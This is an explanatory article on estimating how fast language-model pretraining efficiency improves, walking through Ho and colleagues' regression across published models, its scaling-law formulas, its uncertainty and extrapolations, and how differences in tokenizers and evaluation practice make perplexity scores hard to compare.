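# Estimating the Pretraining Efficiency of Language Models by Regression Across Published Models

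## What does it mean to say that training efficiency doubles every eight months?

Pretraining is more efficient when it takes less computation to bring a language model to a given level of skill at predicting text. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that the computation needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a training run that needed 1,000 machines in January would need about 500 of the same machines in September to produce an equally good model.

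Such rates matter mostly to people who forecast AI. The research organisation Epoch AI says in its newsletter that fast efficiency gains would let leading companies reach a given capability much sooner and let others catch up soon after. It says these gains are also relevant to whether AI systems that do AI research could set off a runaway feedback loop.

### Tokens, parameters and loss

A language model works on text that a tokenizer has split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its parameters, often billions of adjustable numbers, determine those probabilities. Pretraining sets the parameters by having the model predict the next token across an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct tokens more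 probable.

*Large Language Models*, a textbook chapter, lists two stages of training after pretraining, one that teaches a model to follow instructions and one that steers it towards answers people prefer. Many developers now also train models in long step-by-step reasoning. The eight-month figure doesn't include any efficiency gained in these later stages.

The usual score in pretraining is the cross-entropy loss, the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that came next. Lower is better. Suppose a test text has four tokens, and a model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 2.08 and 1.39, so the loss is their average, 1.39. Many papers instead report perplexity, the exponential of the loss, which here is 4. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/4 would get the same score.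 Both measures are calculated per token, so they depend on the tokenizer as well as the model.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For each training token, it takes roughly two operations per parameter to compute the model's prediction and another four to calculate how to adjust the parameters. A model with N parameters trained on D tokens thus requires about 6 × N × D FLOP. DeepMind's 2022 model Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which gives about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

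### The scaling law

Loss falls in a regular way as models grow. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that it follows power laws in model size, data and compute, with some of the trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. The version on which most later work builds comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained over 400 models and fitted this formula to their losses:

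L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted the formula to data points read off one of the original figures and got E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. With these values, doubling the number of parameters cuts the parameter penalty by about 21%. For Chinchilla, the formula gives 1.82 + 0.08 + 0.08, a loss of about 1.97 (the terms shown are rounded).

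Almost all of that loss is irreducible, so developers can reduce only the remaining 0.16 or so. At Chinchilla's scale, doubling training compute and splitting the increase evenly between parameters and tokens lowers the predicted loss by only about 0.02, or less than 2% in perplexity. An error of 0.02 in a reported loss therefore looks like a factor of two in compute, which makes efficiency hard to measure.

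### From a lower loss to a doubling time

An efficiency gain is the factor by which the compute needed to reach a fixed loss falls. Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, had 280 billion parameters but trained on only 300 billion tokens, using about 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP. The refitted formula gives it a loss of 2.00. With the same constants, a model of about 47 billion parameters trained on about 890 billion tokens reaches that loss with the least compute, 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP. This is an efficiency gain of two, and it comes entirely from dividing the compute better between model size and data. Other gains, such as those from a new architecture or a better training procedure, change the formula's constants, so that the same number of parameters and tokens gives a lower loss.

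Effective compute is a model's training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since a reference year. This is the compute that the reference year's methods would have needed for the same result. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured a 25-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2018. The compute in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold over the same years, so they estimated that effective compute grew 7.5 million-fold. They described this part of their paper as speculative, with good reason, because nobody has trained a 2012 design with 7.5 million times the compute.

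The doubling time is how long better methods take to double effective compute while actual compute stays the same. It is also how long they take to halve the compute needed to reach a fixed loss. Some authors prefer to give a yearly factor. If the doubling time is T months, efficiency grows by a factor of 2^(12/T) per year. If efficiency grows by a factor of g per year, the doubling time is 12 × ln 2 / ln g months, so a factor of 3 per year gives a doubling time of about 7.6 months.

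| Doubling time | Efficiency gain per year | Compute needed after one year, if it was 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 64× | 1.6 |
| 3.6 months | 10× | 10 |
| 7.6 months | 3× | 33 |
| 8 months | 2.8× | 35 |
| 9 months | 2.5× | 40 |
| 12 months | 2× | 50 |
| 16 months | 1.7× | 59 |
| 22 months | 1.5× | 69 |
| 24 months | 1.4× | 71 |

The bottom row is the usual pace of Moore's law, the long-run trend in computer hardware. Small differences in doubling time matter a great deal at the fast end of the table and very little at the slow end. Ho and colleagues' 90% interval for their estimate runs from about 2 to 22 months and covers nearly the whole table.

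### Coefficients and intervals

The constants in a scaling law come from regression, which finds the values that bring the formula's predictions as close as possible to the observed losses. Each fitted value, called a coefficient, describes how the loss changes with one variable when the others stay the same. To measure progress, researchers add release date as a variable. Its coefficient describes how much better models become per year at equal size and with equal data. The published models differ in size, data and release date all at once, so the regression has to separate their effects mathematically.

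A different sample of models would have produced somewhat different coefficients, and a confidence interval expresses that spread. If researchers repeatedly drew new samples and computed a 90% interval from each, about 90% of the intervals would contain the true value, provided that the formula is right. In practice they have only one sample, so they often use the bootstrap, which draws new samples at random from the existing data and refits the formula to each. Besiroglu and colleagues did this 4,000 times with their 240 data points.

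Their work also shows that a reported interval can be far too narrow. Hoffmann and colleagues had reported an interval from 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that governs how fast the best model size grows with compute. The bootstrap gave an interval about fifty times as wide. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that the precision originally reported would have required some 600,000 training runs, and the original team probably had fewer than 500. A member of the original team later traced the fault to a setting in the fitting software that stopped the search too early, in both the main fit and the bootstrap refits, so the estimates barely moved from their starting values.

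### Two ways to measure progress

Researchers had used two quite different methods to measure efficiency gains in image recognition before anyone fitted a time trend to language models.

Hernandez and Brown, then at OpenAI, measured how much compute later networks needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 neural network that set off the wave of interest in the field. They trained open-source versions of these networks on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and counted the operations each took to reach AlexNet's accuracy (79.1% of images with the right label among the top five guesses). EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, because it took 22 times fewer passes through the data and half as many operations per pass. A 44-fold gain over seven years means that efficiency doubled about every 16 months.

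This method is appealing because the researcher controls the comparison. Every network is trained on the same images and has to reach the same score, and someone actually trains the old design. Even so, the result depends on choices that look minor. AlexNet came within 0.3 percentage points of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data. Had its developers stopped there, Hernandez and Brown would have reported a 30-fold gain instead of a 44-fold one. Smoothing the schedule for lowering the learning rate often raised the measured efficiency of the newer networks by a factor of two to four.

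A larger limitation is that the method only works for performance levels that some old model has already reached. It would be too expensive to find out by retraining how much compute a pre-2012 system would have needed to match AlexNet. Hernandez and Brown thought their figure was too low for this reason, and suggested extrapolating from scaling laws to fill the gap.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, used roughly that method. They collected published ImageNet results for more than a hundred models, without training any themselves, and estimated the compute and number of images used to train each. They then fitted a formula in which accuracy depends on effective compute and effective data, both of which could grow with the year of publication. They left out re-implementations of older models because they found the reported results unreliable and thought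 newer software might have improved them.

The doubling time is calculated from two coefficients. In the paper's fit, one year of progress adds 0.159 to the term for effective compute, and each unit of the natural logarithm of actual compute adds 0.154. Doubling compute raises its logarithm by 0.693 and so adds 0.107. Progress takes 0.107/0.159 of a year, about eight months, to add as much. The average over bootstrap samples was nine months, with a 95% interval from 4 to 25 months. The upper end is so high because the yearly coefficient is the denominator, so the doubling time becomes very long in samples where that coefficient is close to zero.

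Nine months and 16 months are estimates of the same quantity for the same task, and it is not obvious why they differ. Erdil and Besiroglu suggested the choice of accuracy threshold as one reason. In their model, the halving time depends heavily on the threshold: 7.7 months for an accuracy of 60% (counting only the top guess), 6.7 months for 80%, and less than one month for 88%. AlexNet's accuracy, an easy target by later standards, is near the low end of that range. But even there, their model gives a halving time about half as long as the 16 months that Hernandez and Brown measured, so the threshold cannot fully explain the difference.

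Erdil and Besiroglu also pointed to faster software libraries, which would benefit a modern re-implementation of an old network. This explanation seems weaker, since Hernandez and Brown counted operations, and a faster library carries out the same operations in less time. Better starting values for the old network's parameters would matter more, and Hernandez and Brown believed that their version of AlexNet had them. There may also be little to explain, because 16 months is well inside the interval from 4 to 25 months.

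Researchers later applied both approaches to language models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) used experiments and found that the size of the gains depends on how much compute a model uses. Ho and colleagues, including Erdil and Besiroglu, applied the regression to published language models and arrived at the eight-month figure. The regression could draw on results from hundreds of models that nobody would have paid to train again, but it was limited to whatever sizes, data and test scores their developers chose and reported.

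## How is the rate extracted from hundreds of published models?

Ho and colleagues took most of their data from test scores that other researchers had published. The version of their paper published at NeurIPS 2024, a machine-learning conference, includes no models released after 2023.

### The dataset

A regression over eleven years needs a test that researchers kept using as models improved. Ho and colleagues chose three collections of text on which researchers had reported perplexity for many years. Exams and programming problems would not work because early language models could not do them. WikiText-103 and WikiText-2 consist of Wikipedia articles, and Penn Treebank consists mostly of newspaper text. The two WikiText benchmarks share a test set, but WikiText-103 has a much larger training set and vocabulary.

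Ho and colleagues gathered about 400 language models from about 200 papers, including 25 they evaluated themselves. For each model they needed a perplexity score, publication date, parameter count and training dataset size. If a paper didn't give the parameter count, they took it from an earlier model of the same design or calculated it from the size and number of layers. About 231 models had all four pieces of information. When a paper presented ten or more models, they gave priority to those with the lowest perplexity, so the dataset leans towards each paper's best results.

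They excluded several kinds of model because they expected them to scale differently. A retrieval model looks up passages in an external store while it predicts, so its parameter count leaves out much of what it uses. A cache model raises the probability of words that appeared recently in the test text. Pruning removes parameters after training, so the final count understates the size of the model that was trained. Distillation trains a small model to imitate a large one, and the usual compute figure covers only the small one. Anson Ho, the first author, gives the example of DistilBERT in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of the model it imitated, with 3% of the training compute. In a regression that included many such models, the saving could appear as general progress. They also left out networks designed by automated search,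 as did Erdil and Besiroglu's study of image recognition.

Models from the same paper tend to share methods, data and a testing procedure, so they aren't independent evidence. The paper on the OPT family supplied 14 models. Ho and colleagues therefore kept at most three models per paper, as Erdil and Besiroglu had done.

The published counts of the remaining models differ. The limit removed about 50 more models according to the main text, but about 35 according to an appendix. Elsewhere, Ho and colleagues count 103 transformers (the 2017 network design behind nearly all current language models) and 127 other models after all filtering. The main fit therefore uses somewhere between 180 and 230 models. Most are small by current standards. Among those with known training compute, the middle 80% used between 3.6 × 10¹⁷ and 1.1 × 10²² FLOP, and Chinchilla used over 50 times the upper figure.

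D is the number of tokens in the training dataset, regardless of how many times the model was trained on them. Hoffmann and colleagues had counted every token processed, including repeats. The two definitions give the same number for a model trained on its data once, but some researchers trained for 100 to 1,000 passes over a small dataset, which makes the second count 100 to 1,000 times larger.

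### Adding release date to the scaling law

The scaling law L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β has no place for better methods. Ho and colleagues made room for them by supposing that a model from year Y performs like a larger model with more training data from a reference year Y₀:

N_eff = N × exp(g_N(Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D × exp(g_D(Y − Y₀))

N_eff and D_eff are effective parameters and effective data, and g_N and g_D are their yearly growth rates. If g_D were 0.69, a developer in 2020 would get as much out of one billion tokens as a developer in 2019 got out of two billion.

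The next step is to put N_eff in place of N. The parameter penalty A/N^α becomes A/N^α multiplied by exp(−α × g_N × (Y − Y₀)). The regression estimates the product α × g_N as a single coefficient, α_year. The same substitution in the data penalty produces β_year. With the exponents renamed α_param and β_data, the augmented scaling law is:

L = E + A/N^(α_param) × exp(−α_year(Y − Y₀)) + B/D^(β_data) × exp(−β_year(Y − Y₀))

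A developer can now shrink each penalty by using more parameters or data, or by releasing the model later, when methods are better.

This is a strong simplification. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that, taken literally, it makes every developer's methods equally good at any given date. It also assumes one rate of progress for the whole period. Ho and colleagues tested this second assumption by letting the rate change once, at the start of each year from 2016 to 2020 in turn. Estimated progress was always faster after the change, but the difference was pronounced only for 2017. They found no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, and noted that a smaller one could easily go undetected in their data.

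The version they actually fitted, equation 8 in the paper, looks a little different:

L = exp[a − α_year(Y − Y₀) − α_param ln(N/N₀)] + exp[b − β_year(Y − Y₀) − β_data ln(D/D₀)]

a = a₀ + a_PTB × x_PTB + a_WT2 × x_WT2

b = b₀ + b_PTB × x_PTB + b_WT2 × x_WT2

N₀ and D₀ are minimum values from the dataset, which keep the numbers in a convenient range. The constants a and b take the place of A and B. They differ between benchmarks because a given perplexity is harder to reach on some texts than on others. x_PTB is 1 for scores on Penn Treebank and 0 otherwise, and x_WT2 is 1 for scores on WikiText-2 and 0 otherwise, so both are 0 for WikiText-103. The exponents and yearly coefficients are the same for all three benchmarks, so the fit yields a single rate of progress.

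Equation 8 omits the irreducible loss, E, so it assumes that a perfect model could predict text with no loss, which is certainly false. Ho and colleagues dropped the term because they could not estimate it precisely from their data, and because including it hardly changed the doubling time (the median was 5.4 months with the term and 6.1 without it). However, when they included the term, its fitted value was 0.000 for WikiText-103, 0.214 for Penn Treebank and −0.111 for WikiText-2, and a negative value is impossible. Both fits therefore have practically no irreducible loss on two of the three benchmarks, so comparing them reveals little about the effect of a realistic value. A higher irreducible loss would probably raise the exponents and the yearly coefficients together, in which case the doubling time might not change much, but these two fits are not enough to tell.

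### From coefficients to a doubling time

Effective data have doubled once g_D × (Y − Y₀) reaches ln 2, which is about 0.693. Since β_year = β_data × g_D, the growth rate g_D is β_year/β_data, and the doubling time in years is:

T_D = (β_data/β_year) ln 2

The same argument for parameters gives:

T_N = (α_param/α_year) ln 2

Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so effective compute is about 6 × N_eff × D_eff. When two quantities multiply, their growth rates add, and a doubling time is ln 2 divided by a growth rate. The doubling time for effective compute is therefore:

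T_C = (1/T_N + 1/T_D)^−1

If effective parameters and effective data each doubled every 12 months, effective compute would double every six.

The published coefficients for the preferred version are these:

| Coefficient | Estimate | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| α_param | 0.083 | Doubling the parameters shrinks the parameter penalty by 5.6% |
| α_year | −0.001 | One year enlarges the parameter penalty by 0.1% |
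| β_data | 0.030 | Doubling the dataset shrinks the data penalty by 2.1% |
| β_year | 0.038 | One year shrinks the data penalty by 3.7% |

For data, the growth rate is 0.038/0.030, or about 1.27 per year, so T_D is 0.693/1.27 = 0.55 years. For parameters, it is −0.001/0.083, or about −0.012 per year, so effective parameters were shrinking, but at a rate that would take nearly 60 years to halve them. The two rates add up to about 1.25 per year, which gives a doubling time for effective compute of 0.55 years, or 6.6 months.

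The doubling time, T_D, depends as much on the effect of data as on the effect of time. A year of progress reduces the data penalty by 3.7%, nearly as much as two doublings of the dataset, because each doubling reduces it by only 2.1%. If β_data were twice as large and β_year stayed the same, T_D would be twice as long.

Ho and colleagues report 6.1 months for this version, not 6.6. Rounding cannot explain the gap, because coefficients that round to the published values give between 6.4 and 6.9 months. The 6.6 comes from the coefficients of one fit, while the reported figure is the median doubling time across 100 bootstrap resamples. The doubling time is a ratio, so its median across resamples need not equal the ratio of the original coefficients, especially when the estimates are skewed and vary together. With only 100 resamples, chance could also shift the median by a few tenths of a month.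 The half-month difference is small compared with the uncertainty in either figure.

The regression cannot reliably separate progress in using data from progress in using parameters, so the table does not show that researchers improved only at using data. Across the resamples, when one of the two yearly coefficients is higher, the other tends to be lower. Ho recalls in Epoch AI's newsletter that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes moved most of the gain from data to parameters, while the overall rate for compute was much more stable. The regression also cannot separate better use of data from better data, so cleaner training text counts as progress too.

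Ho and colleagues worried that adding the two rates might mislead, because developers may not split their compute well between parameters and data. As a check, they calculated the lowest loss attainable with a given amount of compute and with twice as much, then calculated how long better methods would take to produce the same improvement. The median was again 6.1 months. This agreement was almost inevitable, because at the best split, a 1% increase in parameters lowers the loss by as much as a 1% increase in data. For small changes, the longer calculation therefore reduces to the formula for T_C. The check confirms the algebra for well-balanced models but adds no new evidence about the rate.

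The definition of D matters more. Because D counts distinct tokens, T_C is a doubling time for parameters multiplied by dataset size. It is a doubling time for compute only if the number of passes over the data stays the same. When Ho and colleagues repeated the estimate counting every processed token, the median fell to 3.0 months. It fell to 1.7 months when they also assumed a single pass wherever a paper did not give the number. When they gave each repeated pass less weight than the one before, the median was 3.4 months without that assumption and 5.8 months with it. They have good reason to distrust the lowest figures, because a model learns much less from a hundredth pass over the same text than from the first. The versions without the assumption also lose about 100 models. All four alternatives still imply faster progress than the main definition does.

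Ho and colleagues also tried a simpler formula that replaces N and D with total compute and fits a single penalty. It gave doubling times of one to five months and an exponent of just 0.004, which would mean that extra compute is nearly useless. They rejected the formula because it treats any two models with the same compute as equally good, even if one has a single parameter and 10²⁴ tokens of training data. This objection matters in practice because the ratio of parameters to data in the real models varied by more than five orders of magnitude.

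### Choosing among specifications

Equation 8 is specification 7 of the fifteen that Ho and colleagues compared. The others allow progress only in the use of parameters or only in the use of data, apply the same yearly improvement to both penalties, or give each benchmark its own rate of progress or its own exponents. Three of them let the exponents differ between architectures or change over time.

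A formula with more coefficients nearly always fits the existing data better, even if the extra ones capture only noise. To counter this, Ho and colleagues used L1 regularization, which minimizes the prediction errors plus a penalty equal to a chosen number δ times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. A coefficient moves away from zero only if this reduces the errors by more than it adds to the penalty. That is probably why two of the four benchmark adjustments in specification 7 came out as 0.000. Ho and colleagues tried six values of δ, from 0 to 0.02, which gave them 90 combinations to compare.

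They ranked the combinations by leave-one-out cross-validation. For each language model in the data, they fitted the formula to all the others, predicted the missing model's loss and recorded the squared error. They then averaged the errors. This is a fair test of prediction, though slightly easy, because up to two other models from the same paper stay in the data.

The table shows the lowest average error that some of the specifications reached at any value of δ. Specifications 16 and 17 have no time trend, and Ho and colleagues included them only for comparison.

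| Specification | Difference from specification 7 | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | None | 0.0468 |
| 8 | No progress in the use of parameters | 0.0467 |
| 9 | No progress in the use of data | 0.0461 |
| 10 | A separate rate of progress for each benchmark | 0.0422 |
| 13 | Separate exponents for transformers | 0.0438 |
| 16 | No progress at all | 0.0629 |
| 17 | No progress, separate exponents for transformers | 0.0567 |

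Specification 10 did best in cross-validation, but Ho and colleagues chose specification 7 because it is simpler and they judged its predictions to be essentially as good. It has ten coefficients instead of fourteen and gives one rate of progress instead of three. The choice seems reasonable for a paper that sets out to report a single rate, but the cross-validation results did not require it. Ten of the other fourteen specifications have slightly lower published errors than 7, mostly by margins too small to mean much.

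Cross-validation supports a time trend. Removing the release-date terms from specification 7 gives specification 16 and raises the error by about a third. Some of that trend may reflect the arrival of the transformer, because giving transformers separate exponents recovers more than a third of the lost accuracy without using release dates.

The test does not show where the progress happened. Specification 8, which attributes all of it to data, predicts about as well as specification 9, which attributes all of it to parameters.

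The errors are also large compared with the effect the regression is meant to measure. An average squared error of 0.047 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.22 in the loss. Ho and colleagues estimate that one year of better methods lowers perplexity by around 10%, or the loss by roughly 0.1, so the typical error for a single model equals about two years of progress. Specification 7 accounts for about 91% of the variation in the losses of held-out models, but by the same arithmetic specification 16 would account for about 88% without using release dates. Most of the fit comes from the benchmark, the model's size and its data. A regression can still find a small trend among large errors if it has enough models and the errors are unrelated to release date and size. The estimated rate depends on that condition much more than a reader might infer from the 91%.

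The headline figure is not the estimate from the preferred specification. Ho and colleagues took nearly all the specifications, each with the δ that predicted best, and pooled the doubling times from their resamples. The median of the pool was 7.5 months, which became "approximately every 8 months" in the abstract. (The preprint from March 2024 had 8.4 months for specification 7 and 7.8 for a similar pool, before the team corrected errors in the data and changed how it combined the specifications.)

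Pooling guards against relying too heavily on one formula, but it also makes the headline rate slower than most of the variations on specification 7. Besides the checks on irreducible loss and the definition of data, one adjustment for differences in vocabulary gave 5.5 months. Another variation gave 4.5 months by replacing the limit of three models per paper with an estimate of how strongly models from the same paper resemble each other.

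These differences matter to forecasters. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) modelled whether AI research could keep accelerating itself with no growth in computing hardware or human staff. The model relied largely on published estimates of the rate of efficiency progress, including Ho and colleagues'. Uncertainty about that rate accounted for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs combined.

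### From eight months to 22,000×

The most quoted number in the paper is an extrapolation. It is that methods from 2014 would have needed about 22,000 times as much compute to match a model from 2023. The nine years between those dates are 108 months, or 14.4 doublings at 7.5 months each, and the multiple is 2^14.4. Ho and colleagues started in 2014 because the earliest model in their dataset with known training compute dates from that year.

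Small changes in the doubling time have enormous effects over nine years. For the last two rows of the table below, Ho and colleagues used a more direct method. They looked for later models that roughly matched an older one and measured how quickly the required compute fell.

| Basis | Doubling time | Gain per year | Gain over nine years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification 7 | 6.1 months | 3.9× | 210,000× |
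| Pooled specifications | 7.5 months | 3.0× | 22,000× |
| Rounded headline | 8 months | 2.8× | 12,000× |
| Models that match Megatron-LM | 11.7 months | 2.0× | 600× |
| Models that match ALiBi | 16.6 months | 1.7× | 90× |

Rounding 7.5 months up to 8 nearly halves the total gain, and the preferred specification implies a gain about ten times larger than the published one. The total also depends on the starting year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* dates the 22,000-fold gain to 2012 to 2023. Two more years at the same rate would raise it to about 200,000-fold. The paper's small-scale experiments on individual innovations accounted for less than a tenfold gain.

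Direct comparisons with Megatron-LM and ALiBi, two models from around 2020, show progress at roughly half the rate the regression gives, or less. Ho and colleagues don't rely on these comparisons because the result depends on which older model one picks, and because few later models have both a similar score and a known amount of compute. Those objections are fair, and a few years of data on a handful of models cannot establish a nine-year trend. But these are the cases where the reduction in compute can be seen without a formula.

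Ho and colleagues also compared the gain from better methods with the growth in actual compute, which they put at around a million-fold since 2014. Together, the two would have increased effective compute about 22-billion-fold. These figures are rough, since the six-month doubling time they cite for compute gives a factor of only about 260,000 over nine years. In a separate calculation, they used Shapley values, which average over the different orders in which the improvements could be credited. They attributed 60–95% of the performance gains to larger models and datasets and 5–40% to better algorithms.

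They caution that they never directly observe a 22,000-fold gain in their dataset, or even a 10,000-fold one. They explain that observing a 22,000-fold gain would require an old model that used 22,000 times as much compute as a recent one and performed no better. For a recent model near the bottom of the dataset's usual range, at 3.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, the matching model from 2014 would have needed about 8 × 10²¹ FLOP. That is close to the top of the range for the whole period up to 2023, and researchers in 2014 are very unlikely to have used so much compute on a single language model.

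The missing observations are therefore not evidence against the figure, but without them it depends entirely on the assumption that efficiency improves by the same factor every year, and equally for small and large models. Ho and colleagues doubt that small models benefit equally, since some innovations may help little or not at all at small scale. They say their work gives no compelling evidence that an extremely small model with all the modern innovations could match a much larger one.

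## Are perplexity scores from different papers comparable?

Ho and colleagues fitted one formula to scores from about 200 papers, which makes sense only if the scores are on the same scale. But each team chose its own tokenizer, prepared the test text in its own way, and decided how much earlier text the model could see at each prediction. Some of these choices change a score as much as several years of research would.

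Ho and colleagues estimate that one year of progress lowers perplexity by 10%, which lowers the loss by −ln 0.9, or 0.105. A scoring choice that lowers perplexity by a fraction p therefore looks like −ln(1 − p)/0.105 years of progress. For a 30% drop, that is 0.357/0.105, or 3.4 years.

### Perplexity per token, per word and per byte

Perplexity is an average over predictions, and the tokenizer determines how many predictions a model makes on a text. Suppose a tokenizer splits English text into an average of 1.3 tokens per word, and a model has a loss of 2.5 nats per token (a nat is the unit of loss when using natural logarithms). The model's perplexity per token is e^2.5, or 12.2. Its loss per word is 1.3 × 2.5 = 3.25 nats, so its perplexity per word is e^3.25, or 25.8. If an older model had a per-word perplexity of 25.8, someone who compared it with the 12.2 would wrongly conclude that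 the newer model was better.

Pieces of words are easier to predict than whole words, because the start of a word often makes the rest predictable. *Objective vs. Search* (2026), a study of what makes a good tokenizer, therefore describes per-token perplexity as biased against tokenizers that produce shorter sequences.

Two formulas correct for this. Let ℓ be the loss per token in nats, and let T, W and B be the numbers of tokens, words and bytes in the test text. (A byte is a unit of computer storage that holds one ordinary English character.)

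word-level perplexity = exp(ℓ × T/W)

bits per byte = (T/B) × ℓ/ln 2

*The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) reports 0.29335 tokens per byte for the tokenizer of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, on a large collection of mostly English text. At that ratio, a loss of 2.5 nats per token is 1.06 bits per byte. Unlike word-level perplexity, bits per byte doesn't require an agreed way of counting words, so it works on any text. Comparisons between languages are harder, and *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) also reports bits per sentence on translations of the same text. The three benchmarks in the regression are all in English, so this difficulty doesn't affect them.

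The formulas correct only the unit. A model still scores better if it is given more of the preceding text, is tested on cleaned-up text, or was trained on text that resembles or contains the test text.

Even after the correction for the tokenizer, untrained models with different tokenizers can get different scores. In *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) considered untrained models that give every token in a vocabulary of size V the same probability. Such a model has a loss of ln V per token, so its bits per byte are (T/B) × log₂ V. A larger vocabulary raises log₂ V and lowers T/B, but the two effects don't cancel. On English web text, the product is lowest for a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens. It differs by 0.88 bits per byte between two released tokenizers that both have 200,000 tokens but form them differently. Schaeffer and Koyejo also prove that no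 metric can meet three conditions at once: the true distribution alone always gets the best score, equal predictions get equal scores, and untrained models tie.

This objection has limited force when the aim is to measure efficiency. A tokenizer is part of a developer's method. If it stores common strings as single tokens, it helps the model predict text, and an estimate of progress should include that benefit. The estimate should exclude differences that come only from dividing the loss by a different number of tokens, and bits per byte excludes these. But the benefit may matter little in practice. Schaeffer and Koyejo compared models trained on the same documents with 85 different tokenizers and found only weak correlations between bits per byte and scores on four benchmarks. The strongest correlation accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in scores.

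Ho and colleagues collected the token-level perplexities that papers reported, but papers have used that term for different quantities. In older work on these benchmarks, a token was a word. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, which introduced GPT-2, Radford, Wu and colleagues divided the total loss by the number of each benchmark's own units, which are words for WikiText and Penn Treebank. Gao and colleagues also used GPT-2's tokenizer but reported WikiText perplexity per GPT-2 token.

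Perplexity per token is easy to confuse with perplexity per word. *Perplexity of fixed-length models*, a documentation page for a popular Hugging Face software library, calculates a perplexity of 19.44 for the second-largest GPT-2 on WikiText-2 and describes it as about the same as the 19.93 in the GPT-2 paper. But the page's figure is per GPT-2 token and the paper's is per word, so the close match is probably a coincidence.

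### The switch to sub-word vocabularies

In an appendix, Ho and colleagues list the main ways evaluations differ. One of the largest differences is vocabulary. They say that switching from a vocabulary of whole words to one that includes pieces of words can lower perplexity by about 30% with no other change to the model.

The figure comes from *Language Models with Transformers* (2019). Wang, Li and Smola took a strong recurrent network, an older design that reads text one token at a time, and replaced its word vocabulary with those of BERT and GPT, two early transformers. Across Penn Treebank and WikiText-2, perplexity fell by an average of 17.8 points with BERT's vocabulary and 10.6 points with GPT's, though Ho and colleagues mention only the larger drop. The starting average was about 58, so these are drops of 31% and 18%, equivalent to 3.5 and 1.9 years of progress.

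Much of the 31% drop in perplexity may come from a change of unit. Wang and colleagues scored the modified networks per sub-word, whereas the original scores were per word. The original perplexity of 58 is a loss of 4.06 per word, and the average of 40 with BERT's vocabulary is a loss of 3.69 per sub-word, a ratio of 1.10. If BERT's tokenizer split these texts into 1.1 pieces per word, the change of unit would account for the whole drop. At 1.3 pieces per word, the modified network would be worse than the original.

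Ho and colleagues expect this effect to appear in their data as a one-time change that exaggerates progress from around the time of GPT. That seems right for papers that switched to scoring per sub-word. It doesn't apply to GPT-2's scores, because Radford and colleagues divided by the number of words.

### Preprocessing, stride and context

The benchmark texts differ from ordinary writing because their creators separated punctuation from words and replaced rare words with a placeholder. *NAS-Bench-NLP* (2020), a benchmark for automated network design, lists a 10,000-word vocabulary for Penn Treebank, with about 5% of the text outside it. A model trained on the benchmark learns to predict the placeholder, but the placeholder occurred only 26 times in GPT-2's 40 billion bytes of training text.

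Radford and colleagues therefore wrote reversible rules that turn the test text back into something closer to normal English, which lowered GPT-2's perplexity by 2.5 to 5 points. Ho and colleagues estimate the effect on WikiText-103 at about 10%, or one year of progress, but it could be larger. The largest GPT-2 scored 17.48 on that benchmark with these rules, so a reduction of 2.5 to 5 points would be 13% to 22% of its score without them.

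Stride is the number of tokens a tester moves the model's window forward at each step when a text is too long for the model to read at once. The second-largest GPT-2 reads up to 1,024 tokens. Cutting the text into separate blocks of 1,024 takes the least compute, but the model then has to predict the first tokens of each block with almost no context. With a shorter stride, the windows overlap and the tester scores only the new tokens in each. In Hugging Face's example, reducing the stride from 1,024 tokens to 512 lowered the same model's perplexity from 19.44 to 16.44, a 15% improvement that is equivalent to 1.6 years of progress.

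Ho and colleagues give a typical effect of about 10%. They note that researchers used longer strides for larger models because those models take a lot of compute to test. This makes newer models look worse than they are, so the regression would underestimate progress.

Some researchers also let a model adapt to the test text during evaluation. Ho and colleagues say this sometimes affects perplexity as much as preprocessing does, and they expect both to mostly add noise. They had already excluded cache models, which adapt in this way.

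Context length is different because it has grown year after year. Models predict better when they can use more of the preceding text. Ho and colleagues combined published measurements of this effect with rough data on how context lengths have grown. They concluded that the yearly drop in loss from longer contexts could be 10–60% as large as the drop from algorithmic progress. If the measured trend includes this gain and should not, 40–90% of the measured rate remains, and the preferred model's doubling time rises from 6.1 months to between 6.8 and 15 months.

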